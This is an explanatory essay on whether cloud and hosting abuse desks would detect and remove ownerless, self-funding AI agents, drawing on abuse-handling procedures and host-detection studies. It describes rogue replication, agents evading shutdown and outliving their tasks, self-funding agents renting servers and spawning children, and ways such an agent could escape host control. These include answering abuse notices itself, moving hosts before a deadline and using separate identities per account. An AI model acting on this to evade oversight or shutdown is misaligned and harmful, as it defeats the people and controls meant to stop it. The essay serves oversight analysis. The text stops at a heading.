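# Would ordinary abuse handling by cloud and hosting companies remove AI agents that have no owner?

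## What is an ownerless AI agent, and why does its host matter?

Hosting providers, or hosts, rent out web space, servers and cloud computing. They also remove harmful customers, such as people who put up phishing pages, control infected computers or send spam, mainly in response to complaints. A complaint goes to the host's abuse desk (the staff and software that handle such messages), which may warn the customer, block the account or disconnect the server. Hosts assume that the customer named on the account is a person or company who can answer the warning and pay the bill. Researchers have recently begun to describe AI agents that could rent a server and keep running on it with no such person or company behind them. Whether ordinary abuse handling would find and remove such an agent depends first on what it is and what keeps it running.

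An AI agent is a program that works on a task by repeatedly calling a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The program sends the model a description of the situation, and the model returns a next step. The program carries out that step, for instance by running a command or making a payment, and sends the result back to the model. This program needs little computing power and can run on a cheap server. The model needs far more and usually runs on another company's machines.

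An ownerless agent is an AI agent that keeps running with no identifiable person or organisation that controls it and answers for it. The definition includes "identifiable" because a host looking at the account would struggle to tell an agent that nobody controls from one that a swindler runs under a false name. Poor supervision alone doesn't make an agent ownerless. Lan Tian (2026), in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, described an agent that ran up costs on Amazon's cloud, AWS, while trying to map a hobbyists' network. Nobody was watching it closely, but it had an owner, and he received the bill.

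### Escape, abandonment and release

An agent can lose its owner by escaping. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, describes "rogue replication", in which one or a few agents copy themselves, acquire computing power, evade shutdown and outlive their original task. The organisation that deployed them may believe it has decommissioned them. According to the framework, their actions remain attributable to the organisation, although no one there oversees them. A host that traced an escaped agent could therefore contact the organisation, but the organisation might be able to stop the agent only by asking the host to do it.

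*The AI Risk Spectrum* (August 2025) listed what models could already do towards such an escape. They could start cloud servers, write self-spreading code and copy out their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) where security was simple. They still fell short at passing identity checks, setting up lasting deployments and getting past realistic security. Models have improved much since, so those gaps may have narrowed. Identity checks are the only item on the list that a host controls directly.

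An agent can be abandoned without having misbehaved. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) imagines agents that earn enough to cover their own running costs on a blockchain, a ledger that thousands of computers maintain jointly and that no single party can switch off. The owner dies, loses the cryptographic key that controls the agent, or belongs to an online collective that drifts apart. The ledger doesn't record this, and the agent keeps trading. The paper is speculative design, a fiction set in 2035, and offers no evidence that abandoned agents are common. On an ordinary rented server, the agent would usually stop sooner, because the owner's payment card would expire and the host would suspend the account. An abandoned agent outlasts its owner only if it earns money or somebody has paid far in advance.

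Hu and Fangting point to one existing system, Spore.fun, launched in 2024, whose agents hold their own wallets, issue crypto tokens to raise money and breed successors. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) are less impressed by it in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, noting that most systems of this type depend on a single source of income, typically memecoins, and that a policy change at one platform can ruin them.

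The remaining route is deliberate release, in which somebody gives an agent its own money and then gives up control. Qu and colleagues call this "launch-and-detach" and think some developers would do it as an open-ended experiment, much as Bitcoin began. In their account, each copy of the agent might keep its own wallet, share one with the other copies and the developer, or pay the developer a kind of tax on its surplus. They expect the shared and taxed arrangements to come first because those pay the developer. If they are right, the commercially attractive designs leave a trail of payments to a person, and a fully detached agent is more likely to come from a hobbyist or an ideologue than from a business.

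### What keeps an agent running

Any of these agents needs a server for its loop, access to a model, and a way to pay. Qu and colleagues write the condition for an agent to support itself as

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

where the left side is expected revenue over some period, say a week, and the right side adds up the costs of that period: calls to the model, other paid tools, the server and its storage, transaction fees, and the waste from failed attempts. An agent with a starting fund can run at a loss for as long as the fund lasts. Beyond that it has to earn, and Qu and colleagues found only limited evidence in April 2026 that agents could do so over long periods. The benchmark they cite, in which the best agents completed 2.5 per cent of realistic freelance projects, tested systems from 2025, and newer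 ones probably do better.

The agent can pay a service for access to a model, in which case both that service and the server's host can cut it off. Or it can run its own copy of the weights, which removes its dependence on the service but requires much larger machines. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. A server with eight Nvidia H100 graphics processors has 640 gigabytes of processor memory, so the agent would need two such servers, or one if the model were compressed. Buying that much capacity is far more conspicuous than buying a small server that only runs the loop.

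Having its own money gives an AI agent less independence than promoters suggest. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of projects that combine the two technologies, distinguishes autonomy of intelligence (acting on one's own perception and learning) from autonomy of execution (running without anyone being able to stop it). A crypto wallet lets an agent pay without a human approving each purchase, but whoever operates the model or the server can still turn the agent off. The wallet can also be a weak point. Qu and colleagues observe that nobody can disable a wallet on the blockchain itself. But many agents pay in stablecoins, which are digital tokens that a company issues and keeps at the value of a dollar. Hu and Fangting list freezing by the issuer among the few controls that would still work on an ownerless agent.

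### Kinds of hosting

How much a host knows about a customer, and what the customer can run, depends on the product the customer rents. The cheapest is shared web space, where the host keeps many customers' websites on one machine. Each customer can upload pages and small scripts but has no control over the machine. Shared web space is poorly suited to programs that must run day and night. It matters here mostly because it hosts so many phishing pages, which research on removals has focused on.

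A virtual server is a share of a physical machine that behaves like a whole computer. A customer can rent one for a few dollars a month and install anything on it, including an agent's loop. The large clouds (AWS, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud) sell virtual servers alongside other services, such as storage and databases, and customers can order all of them through software. An agent with access to a cloud account can therefore rent its next server with a command. To run a model from its weights, a customer can rent machines with graphics processors from the large clouds, smaller specialists, or marketplaces where owners rent out spare machines.

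A reseller rents capacity from a larger host and rents it out to its own customers, so the larger host's account is in the reseller's name. If an agent rents from the reseller, the larger host, which owns the hardware, may have no information about the agent.

### How close 2026 came

Two projects announced in February 2026 came close to deliberately releasing ownerless agents. One was announced on 17 February by Sigil Wen, the founder of a venture named Conway, who wrote on X that he had built the first AI that "earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human", according to CryptoRank. The project's own description, Conway Research's *Automaton*, says that when the software first starts, it creates a crypto wallet and uses it to sign in for an access key, without giving an email address or name. The agent then works in a continuous loop and checks its balance. When funds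 run low, it switches to a cheaper model and drops tasks that can wait, and it stops when the balance reaches zero. If it makes enough money, it can rent another server, fund a "child" agent's wallet and write the child's first instructions.

Conway Cloud sells agents the servers, along with access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others, for stablecoins. Conway Research promises "No human account setup required." Agents pay through x402, which *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) describes as an open standard that lets websites charge agents in stablecoins.

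These are the seller's claims, and outsiders have checked few of them. Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, an article on a crypto-friendly site, confirmed the design (no account, no identity check) but added that delivery at any meaningful scale was "yet to be verified". Blockworks' *Thursday links* looked at the wallet of Wen's own agent and found 42.17 USDC, a stablecoin balance worth about $42. Qu and colleagues cite one low-cost model whose maker puts its running cost at roughly a dollar an hour. At that rate, the balance would have lasted less than two days. None of these accounts documents an automaton that covered its costs from its own earnings. The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence* gives reason for caution about such projects in general. It reported on academic research into more than 1,900 crypto-AI projects, which found no clear evidence on most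 agent platforms that the agents executed trades autonomously.

Each automaton also had a human behind it, at least at the start. The setup program asks for a name, a first instruction and the creator's address, and the creator can top up the agent's funds and has the right to audit every change it makes to itself. Wen wrote that he had bought more physical servers for Conway Cloud. An automaton that lost its creator would therefore still run on the machines of one identifiable company, which could switch it off. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected in principle that the project lengthens the distance between humans and what their AI does. *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?*, a report by the French crypto site Cryptoast, also raises the practical objection that the "sovereign" agent depends on models run by highly centralised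 companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

The other case is smaller and more concrete. It involves OpenClaw, which Willison (2026) describes as an open-source agent tool that runs on the user's own device and connects to messaging services. On 11 February Roland Bewick posted that his OpenClaw agent had set up a "child" agent by renting a virtual server from the company LNVPS and buying model credits from another, PayPerQ, paying for both in bitcoin from a wallet made by the company Alby. Cryptoast's *Bitcoin rend possible la première reproduction d'un agent IA OpenClaw* names the parent agent as Molty21 and the child as AuTomek, and quotes PayPerQ as calling it the first documented case of an agent buying its credits autonomously. Alby (2026) claims it was a first for both suppliers and calls the whole affair an "experiment".

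PayPerQ's remark is the closest to outside confirmation, but PayPerQ is a supplier with a commercial interest. Alby's own report is an even stranger source, because according to Cryptoast the child agent wrote it after starting work on Alby's communications. Neither agent was ownerless. The podcaster Jake, in his notes to an interview with Bewick, describes the parent as Bewick's personal assistant, and under Alby's published instructions, a person sets up the wallet and then connects the agent to it. Still, if the accounts are accurate, software bought the two things an agent most needs, a server and a model, without human intervention. If Bewick had abandoned the agents the next day, LNVPS would have kept hosting the child until the money ran out.

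Larger companies also let agents open accounts, but on different terms. Since 30 April 2026, an agent has been able to open an account with Cloudflare, a major network and hosting company, and start a paid subscription, but it does so on behalf of a user (Cloudflare, 2026).

### A single point of failure?

People who consider ownerless agents a minor danger argue that a lone agent on a large cloud has a single point of failure. Qu and colleagues accept this for an agent that can pay its way but cannot move. Such an agent depends on one host or one account, and shutting that down disables it, however much money it has. A large cloud can drop a customer for breaking the law, bringing bad publicity or causing trouble with the card companies. To avoid such hosts, the agent would have to use ones at the fringes of the market and keep hiding there, while every extra job it took on left more traces.

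One host's refusal may do little to stop an agent if another host will sell to it. Some suppliers take cryptocurrency and don't ask for names, and buyers report renting even machines with eight H100s without an identity check. Where a host does ask for identification, the agent might rent through a company, perhaps one with no human members. Qu and colleagues conclude that centralised control "affects prevalence, not existence".

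That reply assumes the agent can rent a new server, transfer its keys and memory, and resume work before the old server is shut down, or else keep enough spare copies running that hosts must remove them faster than it can replace them. Bewick's experiment included renting a server but did not test a move under pressure, and Qu and colleagues acknowledge that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet. Reducing the number of ownerless agents would also be valuable, even if some survived. If hosts removed most of them within days, few would remain, and those would spend much of their income on staying online.

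The single-point argument also has a gap, because it assumes the host knows that an agent has no owner. A host will notice by itself when a customer stops paying. But when the bills are paid and nobody is visibly harmed, someone has to work out that the server runs an agent with no one behind it and convince the host, which then needs a reason to turn away the income. Both sides are therefore predicting how hosts behave, and two decades of complaints about phishing, malware and spam provide a record of that behavior.

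## What happens to an abuse complaint once it is sent?

Suppose a machine is guessing passwords on a small company's server. The company's logs contain the time of each attempt and the attacker's IP address (the number that identifies a connection to the internet), but no name. To complain, the company has to find out which host the address belongs to. The five regional registries that hand out blocks of addresses publish a directory, WHOIS, where the company can look this up. M3AAWG (2015), an industry group that fights spam and malware, advises hosts to keep their directory entries accurate and to list a mailbox for complaints. Under RFC 2142, an internet standard from 1997, that mailbox should be abuse@ followed by the host's domain name.

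The company can describe the attack in an ordinary email. Organisations that send thousands of complaints need a fixed format so that the host's software can read them. An email in the Abuse Reporting Format (ARF) contains a plain-language note, a set of labelled fields, and a copy of the spam message or at least its headers. X-ARF extends the idea to other kinds of network abuse, such as password guessing, where there may be no message to attach.

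Many large hosts prefer to receive complaints through a web form. According to AWS's *Abuse reporting FAQs*, the form is the quicker way to report abuse, and a report of an attack should include the source and destination IP addresses and ports, the times and time zone, and log extracts. Anyone reporting many addresses can email a spreadsheet.

### Reports that never arrive

In June 2018 abuse.ch, a Swiss project that tracks malware, began sending automated complaints to the owners of networks that hosted it. Many bounced, for reasons that abuse.ch lists in *Measuring Reaction Time of Abuse Desks* (2018). Some mailboxes didn't exist because the registry entry was out of date, and others were full. Spam filters rejected reports for containing a malicious link, which a report about a malware site has to contain. Some hosts replied with a link that the sender had to click to confirm the address,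 and a few accepted complaints only through a web form. Both methods block automated complaints. Where complaints went to the ordinary support desk, its system sometimes refused mail from anyone who wasn't a customer.

Even when reports got through, some hosts' replies were hard to match to them. GoDaddy and DreamHost, for example, replied under a new subject line without including the original complaint, so abuse.ch couldn't tell which report they were answering. Very few hosts had adopted X-ARF, a standard format for abuse reports.

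Parts of this process have improved. Since February 2024, EU law has required hosts to offer an easy electronic way to report illegal content. Hosts have also bought software that sorts incoming reports. Hetzner, a large German host, began moving network-abuse cases to a dedicated system in February 2026, according to a copy of its status notice in Pingoru's *Hetzner incident* (2026). The new system lets accused customers see all the log files in their case, so it helps them more than the people complaining.

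Automated reporters still run into some of the old obstacles. AWS has no API for abuse reports, and OVHcloud's *Terms of use for the abuse form* require the sender to click a link in an email before the company will process a report. abuse.ch gave no figures for how often each failure occurred, so it's hard to say how much delivery has improved.

### Inside the abuse desk

When the report arrives, someone has to work out what it concerns. Abusix, which sells abuse-desk software, describes how DigitalOcean, an American cloud company, handled reports before becoming an Abusix client. An analyst read the report, checked whether each address belonged to DigitalOcean, opened a case, notified the customer and sometimes tracked the outcome. One report could take from a few minutes to hours, because a single email might contain hundreds of complaints.

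A machine that guesses passwords has probably attacked more than one victim, so the host may receive several complaints about it. M3AAWG recommends a searchable ticket system so that staff can gather these complaints. Scaleway, another French cloud company, groups reports about the same issue on the same resource into one case.

The desk then ranks the case. M3AAWG's suggested five-level scale puts child exploitation at the top, followed by command-and-control servers (from which criminals direct infected computers) and attacks that flood a target with traffic. Phishing, malware and password guessing are medium priority, and spam is low. Port scanning, in which a machine probes others to see which services respond, is in the lowest class. Lan Tian's agent, which set out to map a hobbyists' network, would probably have ended up there. The scale ranks cases by harm and has no entry for a server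 with no accountable person behind it. M3AAWG adds that a massive spam campaign may deserve more urgency than a command-and-control server whose infected computers are dormant, so a complaint about a quiet agent would probably have to wait even if the host accepted it.

Next, the host matches the address to a customer. Cloud addresses move between customers, and AWS's *Abuse notice FAQs* say that staff consider which address was active when the reported activity happened. So a complaint that doesn't give a time may point to the wrong customer, or to nobody.

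Many complaints fail on such details. Worldstream (2026), a Dutch company that rents out servers, received 8,265 notices in 2025 and acted on about 20 per cent of them. Of the rest, 35 per cent concerned material that wasn't on its network, 26 per cent didn't identify the content or service well enough, 20 per cent lacked evidence, and 17 per cent concerned something already offline. Only 3 per cent failed because Worldstream found the reported content or activity acceptable. Complaints about network abuse, the category that would include the password guessing, led to action slightly more often than average, in 23 per cent of cases.

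Copyright complaints take up much of an abuse desk's time, and a careful report about an unusual server joins the same queue. Copyright and trademark complaints made up most of Worldstream's notices. OVHcloud received about 3.3 million reports of all kinds between 17 February and 31 December 2024, according to *OVHcloud — EU DSA transparency*, an independent transcription of the company's figures. About 924,000 fell under the EU's rules on illegal content, and 86 per cent of those concerned intellectual property. Cloudflare received 124,872 copyright reports about content it hosted in the first half of 2025, up from 11,508 in the previous half-year, according to its *Transparency Report H1 2025*. It acted on 44 per cent of the 2025 copyright reports and on 31 per cent of 131,405 phishing reports. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, complains in its *Transparency Report Update* (2026)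 of monitoring services that use AI to send copyright notices in bulk.

### Deadlines, suspension and appeal

After receiving a complaint, the host usually writes to its customer, who controls the server. In its *Guideline for locked products* (2020), Hetzner tells customers that it has no software access to their machines and cannot see exactly what is happening on them.

The customer often has one day to respond. AWS warns that it may block resources or suspend the account if it hears nothing within 24 hours. Contabo's *Are There Any Restrictions on The Content Allowed on My Server?* sets the same limit for fixing the problem and replying. Google Cloud states a "limited time window" in each email. Hetzner's *Digital Services Act* describes a slower process in which the company sets a reasonable deadline, sends an automated reminder after it passes, and has an employee check the content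 before locking the IP address. OVHcloud also forwards admissible reports to the customer, but a reply in its forum thread *Why is OVH not reacting to abuse /or reacting late ?* gave no fixed handling time and said it depended on factors such as discussions with the customer and the legal context.

Some hosts cut off service before asking the customer to explain. Time4VPS's *Abuse issue handing* says that the company suspends a virtual server over spam, attacks, malware or phishing, then allows three days for an explanation. DigitalOcean's *My Droplet is sending an outgoing flood or DDoS* says that when a server floods others with traffic, the company disables the server's normal internet access but leaves the customer a recovery console.

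Suspension can affect one machine or everything the customer runs. AWS calls suspension rare and tries to disable only the resource at fault. Google suspends a whole project, the unit in which customers group their servers and data. According to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, this shuts down whatever is running, and Google marks the project for deletion after nine months. When hosts consider closing an account permanently, M3AAWG advises them to weigh the number and type of offences and how quickly the customer dealt with them, but also how long the customer has stayed and how large the account is.

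Customers can object at most of these points, with mixed results. Google Cloud says on its community site that appeals sometimes take up to three weeks. The operator of a relay for the Tor anonymity network wrote in *Alleged Netscan Hetzner* (2025) that Hetzner locked his IP address for about ten hours on Christmas Day over a scan he disputed. Hetzner lifted the lock after he contacted the company, but the case stayed open.

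### What a host gains and loses by acting

Handling complaints earns a host nothing, and a wrongful suspension can lose it a customer and damage its reputation. In 2019 an automated DigitalOcean system flagged a customer for heavy processor use. Staff restored access but forgot to mark the account as approved, so the system flagged it again. DigitalOcean admits in *An update on last week's customer shutdown incident* that the second review came nearly 29 hours after the customer had replied, and that the reviewer then refused to restore access. The company's leadership stepped in after the customer complained on Twitter. Incidents like this give a host reason to question customers before suspending them, especially large ones.

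If a host doesn't act on a complaint, blocklist operators may add its addresses to their lists, which makes it harder for its other customers to send email. The company that provides the host's internet connection may also object.

Resellers slow the process because the larger host knows only the reseller. M3AAWG warns that resellers can sell to other resellers, each adding a possible delay. For example, SolidVPS's *My service was suspended due to an abuse claim* describes how the small host receives a complaint from its own supplier, passes it on, and gives its customer another 24 hours.

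### What the law requires

In the European Union, the main law is the Digital Services Act (DSA). Article 6 protects a host from liability for what its customers store, as long as the host doesn't know the material is illegal. Once the host knows, it keeps the protection only if it acts "expeditiously" to remove the material or block access. Article 6 doesn't require removal, but a host that ignores a good notice risks liability under whatever national law the material breaks.

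Under Article 16, hosts must let anyone submit a notice of illegal content electronically. The notice should explain why the content is illegal and exactly where it is. It gives the host knowledge of the illegal content if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A complaint that a server runs an AI agent with no owner would probably not meet this test, because it doesn't identify anything illegal. The host could then ignore the complaint and keep its protection.

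Under Article 17, a host that removes content or suspends a service because of illegal content or a breach of its terms must also tell the customer the facts behind the decision, its legal or contractual ground, and how to appeal. This duty applies only if the host has the customer's electronic contact details.

A host can also act under its own terms, but some rarely record doing so. Worldstream based 1,641 of its 1,642 actions in 2025 on illegality and one on its terms. Akamai (2026), which delivers and hosts content for other companies, attributed its actions in the first half of 2025 to its terms. The records may differ partly because the two companies classify the same kind of case differently.

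American law is strict about copyright and much looser about most other complaints. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a host that receives a valid notice must promptly remove the material to stay protected from damages, and it must have a policy for terminating repeat infringers. M3AAWG's guidance therefore moves copyright to the second or third of its five levels in North America, equal to or above phishing. For most other material, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects hosts from civil claims over what customers publish, even after a complaint. US law has no comparable notice procedure for password guessing.

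American authorities have other ways to put pressure on hosts. In August 2025 the Anti-Robocall Multistate Task Force (2025), a group of state attorneys general, sent DigitalOcean a formal notice about illegal automated calls. The notice cited federal telecommunications rules, including a duty to answer requests to trace a call within 24 hours. Each rule of this kind covers one type of harm, so a complaint about an agent would have to fit one of them.

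### When nobody answers, and when an agent does

Forwarding a complaint works only if a responsible person reads it. That can still happen when an escaped agent runs on its developer's account. AWS, for instance, sends notices to the account's main contact and to its security contact if it has one, so the developer would learn that the agent was still running.

If the owner has died or lost interest, the notice may go unread, but hosts can act without a reply. SolidVPS suspends the service automatically after 24 hours. Akamai's system can restrict the customer's network access automatically, though staff handle some categories by hand. DataPacket tells customers that if they don't communicate, it must assume the abuse is continuing. Even Hetzner's lock on an IP address would stop most agents, because they could no longer reach a model on another company's machines. An abandoned agent that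 draws one valid complaint and cannot read the account's mail would therefore probably lose its server within days. It might survive if the host suspends only at its discretion, or if the problem had stopped by the time someone checked.

An agent that opened the account itself can read the notice and reply. *Abuse notices*, from the German host netcup, asks for a detailed list of clean-up steps, confirmation that all malicious files are gone, and measures to prevent a repeat. It warns that "Problem solved, please reactivate" is not enough. Google wants a clear explanation of the fix but doesn't need the code. In the password-guessing case, the agent could find the program responsible, stop it, change the settings that let it run, and describe all this in a few paragraphs. Current models can do each of these things.

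The published procedures check that the reply comes from someone who controls the account. Google Cloud requires customers to sign in as the project's owner before appealing, and Hetzner takes unlock requests through the customer's account. An agent that set up the account would have the necessary passwords. None of the procedures described here includes a check that a human wrote the reply. SolidVPS promises not to interrupt the service if the customer responds in time, and closes the case once the problem is permanently fixed.

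This is a good result for the company under attack, because the attack has stopped. But the agent is still running, and the host has learned nothing about who owns it. The host may even trust the customer more. M3AAWG suggests that hosts reserve wider privileges, such as creating more servers, for customers who have stayed over a year, act early against abuse and respond to requests. An agent that answered every complaint well could qualify.

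Forwarding works worst when the complaint is that the agent has no owner. The host would send the accusation to the agent, which could deny it or use the time before the deadline to move elsewhere. The person complaining may not be able to prevent the forwarding. Guilmette (2019), in *AS24940 Hetzner*, wrote that Hetzner had refused to process his report about an extortion spammer until he allowed the company to forward it to that customer.

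M3AAWG makes an exception for fraudulent accounts, telling hosts not to alert the people behind them or let them retrieve their data. An agent that signed up under a false name would fall under this exception, but only if the host discovered the falsehood. Worldstream could discover it, because the company verifies official identity documents for individual customers and may reassess a customer after "signals from abuse handling". A polite, well-documented reply would not satisfy a request for new proof of identity, so the agent would need a real person's help or a convincing forgery. However, Worldstream doesn't promise to make that request after every complaint, and it has little reason to if the customer has just fixed the fault.

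## Do hosts notice misuse that nobody has reported?

An agent that does no visible harm may never draw a complaint. Whether its host would notice it anyway depends on how closely hosts monitor their customers. Between 2010 and 2014, several groups of researchers tested this by renting accounts, misusing them in ways that couldn't hurt outsiders, and waiting to see whether the hosts reacted. In most of these tests, the researchers owned the targets, so no victim complained and the hosts had to detect the misuse themselves.

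### Staged break-ins at 22 web hosts

Canali, Balzarotti and Francillon (2013) ran the most thorough test in *The Role of Web Hosting Providers in Detecting Compromised Websites*. They rented shared web space from 12 of the most popular hosts worldwide and from 10 regional hosts in countries including Algeria and Indonesia. At each host, they opened five accounts and staged a different compromise on each one, acting as both the careless customer and the attacker.

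| What the researchers staged | How often | What would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Tricking an online shop's database into releasing (invented) credit card numbers | Every hour | A free web filter, which blocked every attempt |
| Uploading a web shell (a script for controlling a site remotely) and adding infectious code to the shop's home page | Every hour | The same filter, in part; some antivirus programs |
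| Uploading a copy of a real Bank of America phishing kit, which simulated victims then filled in | Upload every six hours, victims four times an hour | Free monitoring software, which raised two serious alerts |
| Running a disguised program that contacts a chat server, as infected computers do to receive orders | Every hour | One firewall rule |
| Uploading a known web shell and the Ramnit worm with a "stolen" password | Every six hours | Most antivirus programs |

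The attacks were harmless to others. Only someone who sent a password the team had built in could exploit the shop's flaws, and the phishing kit could not store or send what visitors typed. But the team designed the attacks to be easy to notice, and had checked beforehand that ordinary tools would catch them.

In 25 days, one host out of 22 noticed anything. On the 17th day it told the customer that it had found the web shell, and threatened to suspend the service unless the customer replied within 24 hours. It didn't mention the worm in the same directory, so Canali and colleagues think that an automatic virus scan produced the message and that no employee looked at the files. The 22 hosts weren't a random sample. If they had been, and if a fifth of all such hosts could notice these attacks, there would be only about a one in twenty chance that at most one of the 22 would notice.

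Some hosts stopped an attack without saying anything about it. Eighteen blocked the disguised program, half by disabling the function that launches programs and half by blocking outgoing connections to the chat port. None asked the customer why a hidden program was attempting the same connection every hour for weeks. The researchers could record only what hosts did or told the customer, so staff may have seen the attempts and decided that a blocked connection needed no follow-up. General restrictions like these could also stop an agent's program on shared web space without the host ever learning that it was an agent.

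Canali and colleagues also tried six paid monitoring services, costing up to $30 a month, for ten days per attack. None sent a warning. One listed the web shell as suspicious on a page the customer had to log in to see. The same service later detected the infectious home page, but only the day after the researchers reported it to public blacklists, at least one of which probably passed the report on.

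Owners of sites that criminals had actually broken into reported something similar. The security company Commtouch and the anti-malware organisation StopBadware surveyed 600 of these owners in 2012, in a study that Canali and colleagues cite. Of those surveyed, 49 per cent had learned of the break-in from a browser warning and 7 per cent from their host. The respondents volunteered, so the percentages are rough.

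### What changed when complaints arrived

From the 25th day, the researchers sent each host one complaint a day about the phishing kit and the worm, posing as ordinary web users who had received a link. Half of the hosts never answered. Of the 11 that did, seven replied on the same day or the next, while the slowest took 16 days on average. Canali and colleagues' talk slides give an average delay of 28 hours for global hosts and 79 hours for regional ones. A third of the hosts responded within about a day to misuse that almost all of them had overlooked for more than three weeks.

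A reply didn't always lead to a removal. Five hosts suspended at least one account, four removed files, and one forwarded the complaint to the customer. One host threatened to suspend the account within hours, but the phishing pages were still there several days later. An agent that ignored that threat would have kept running. Another host found the web shell, overlooked the worm, and asked the person complaining whether to remove the shell. Another deleted everything in the account, including clean files. The researchers judged that only three of the 22 hosts had handled the true complaints well. In the paper's conclusion, they report that 36 per cent "reacted", but they don't explain how this figure relates to the half that replied.

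To test whether hosts verify complaints, the team also complained about harmless pages. It replaced the contents of two accounts at each host with a page of news headlines and a photograph. One complaint said the site offended the sender's religion, and the other said it looked like a phishing page. The team sent these complaints to 19 hosts because the other three had already closed the accounts.

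Nine hosts didn't reply. The researchers counted silence as correct behaviour here, but admit that this overstates the hosts' performance. Eight of the nine had also ignored the true complaints. Four or five hosts (the paper's text and table differ) looked at the page and replied that it was clean.

Three regional hosts acted against the clean sites. One suspended the account, one deleted the pages, and one reset the customer's password and disabled the home page and the photograph as malicious files. Two more hosts threatened suspension but did not follow through. Two of these five had ignored the true complaints about phishing pages and malware. Hosts like these might happen to act on a vague complaint about an agent, but they might also act on a malicious complaint about anyone else. Later notification trials varied the sender and the wording to find out what makes hosts act.

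### Who the customer was

Some of the hosts that paid little attention to what customers did checked their identities more carefully. Seven of the 12 global hosts asked for copies of a government photo ID and the payment card for at least one account, but only one of the seven checked every account. One of the 10 regional hosts blocked a sign-up because the billing address didn't match the location of the IP address. Three other regional hosts let customers register on a single page and never asked for proof of identity.

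The researchers signed up under their own names with their institute's billing details, so the test measured how often hosts asked for documents but not how well they would have recognised forged ones. Two global hosts asked for documents after the account was active, and took the site offline for several hours in the meantime. An agent that had passed an easy sign-up could still have faced such a check later.

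Suspended customers could usually get their accounts restored by writing to the host. One global host asked for an email, and another for a scanned letter or fax, stating that the customer had fixed the problem and would obey the terms. Regional hosts often accepted a short email explaining what had gone wrong. One regional host asked for a scan of the customer's identity card.

Identity also mattered in an episode the researchers hadn't planned. After the first complaints, one global host closed the account and gave the customer 15 days to recover the files. A second host then closed an account. Within a few hours, the team lost every account it held at these two hosts and at a third, which had never answered a complaint. Some of the lost accounts had drawn no complaints. The same support staff sent the same text for all three companies, saying that the account had been "flagged for fraud".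 Canali and colleagues concluded that the companies either used one outside support firm or shared information, and that someone had matched the personal details on the accounts.

An agent that rented several servers under one name or payment card could lose them all this way. Using a different name for each account would make the accounts much harder to link. Even here, the hosts looked for related accounts only after receiving complaints about individual ones.

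### Attacks from rented servers

The tests on virtual servers, where an agent is more likely to run, were smaller. In 2010 two security consultants, David Bryan and Michael Anderson, used servers rented from Amazon to attack the network of a client, a small financial company that had asked for the test. Three servers were enough to take the company offline, and the test cost $6. In this case the victim did complain, but Anderson said that Amazon never answered. Dark Reading's *Cloud-Based Denial Of Service Attacks Looming, Researchers Say* (2010) reported that Amazon wouldn't discuss the case, but said that it investigated every claim and could shut down abusive software more easily on its own servers than anyone could on the wider internet.

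*Botclouds*, a 2011 paper by Clark, Warnier and Brazier, describes two tests in which researchers at Delft University of Technology used servers rented from a leading cloud company to attack only their own web server. In the first, 20 rented servers flooded the web server with requests, and within ten seconds it could no longer deliver a page. In the second, 1,000 rented servers each cast one fake vote in an online poll. Together, the tests took less than a day and cost about 100 euros, and the cloud company neither detected nor stopped them.

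The first test shows little about whether hosts notice misuse, because the flood lasted one minute and hardly any host could have stepped in during that time. The second test is more relevant to agents. Each server made one ordinary web request, so no server would have looked suspicious by itself. But one customer was starting and stopping a thousand servers, and the cloud company could have seen that in its own records without inspecting any traffic.

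In 2012 Stratsec, an Australian security consultancy owned by the defence company BAE Systems, ran a longer test. Its team rented up to ten virtual servers from each of five common cloud providers and used them to attack its own machines over 21 days. According to Stratsec's *botCloud*, the servers scanned ports, guessed passwords, sent well-known malware and flooded a web server. Some attacks ran for nearly 48 hours without a break. None of the providers cut a connection, slowed the traffic, sent a warning or suspended an account. One blocked a few standard ports by default, but the team got around this.

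The attacks needed few resources. At one cloud, the servers used less than 20 per cent of their processor capacity on average, so a host that watched only for overloaded machines would have missed the attacks. It would have had to recognise a port scan or a stream of password guesses.

TechCentral.ie's *Undetected access allows botnet-like abuse of cloud computing* (2012) added that the clouds would probably have shut the servers down once a victim complained, and that David Harley of the antivirus company ESET could not say how typical the five clouds were. Five is also a small sample. Even if 45 per cent of clouds would have noticed such attacks, a random sample of five would include none of those clouds about one time in twenty.

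### A network built from free trials

In 2014 Rob Ragan and Oscar Salazar of the security company Bishop Fox showed that a customer might not have to pay. They wrote software that signed up for free trials at cloud services and confirmed the email addresses automatically. According to Dark Reading's *Researchers Create Legal Botnet Abusing Free Cloud Service Offers* (2014), they obtained hundreds of machines at some services and used the network to run large port scans and test cryptocurrency mining. Two-thirds of the 150 services they examined checked only an email address.

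Peters (2014), in *CloudBot*, reports a total of 1,000 accounts at roughly 150 services, mostly small companies and resellers of larger clouds. Softpedia's *Cloud Botnets Used for Mining Crypto Currency*, which relies on a report in Wired, mentions only about 15 services and says the machines could have mined up to $1,750 in cryptocurrency a week. If that mining estimate is roughly right, an agent with the same software would have had free servers and, at 2014 prices, an income.

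None of these reports records whether a host noticed the two men. The talk's abstract, in InfoconDB's *CloudBots* (2014), includes the claim that nobody blocks or takes over such a network, but the speakers had an interest in making the network sound robust.

Peters does mention that some hosts were watching for misuse, though by other people. Ragan and Salazar found that certain services had switched off their free trials before the two could try their software there, in one case explicitly because of suspected abuse by criminals. Amazon had also tightened its sign-up over the previous few years, and by 2014 it required a credit card and a text-message check. Hosts may have noticed abuse of free trials because it costs them money directly, and a small service that rents its machines from Amazon has to pay Amazon for every fake customer. Heavy use of a processor likewise prompted DigitalOcean's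 mistaken flag in 2019. An agent that pays for a small server and uses it lightly gives the host no such reason to look.

### Why hosts watched so little

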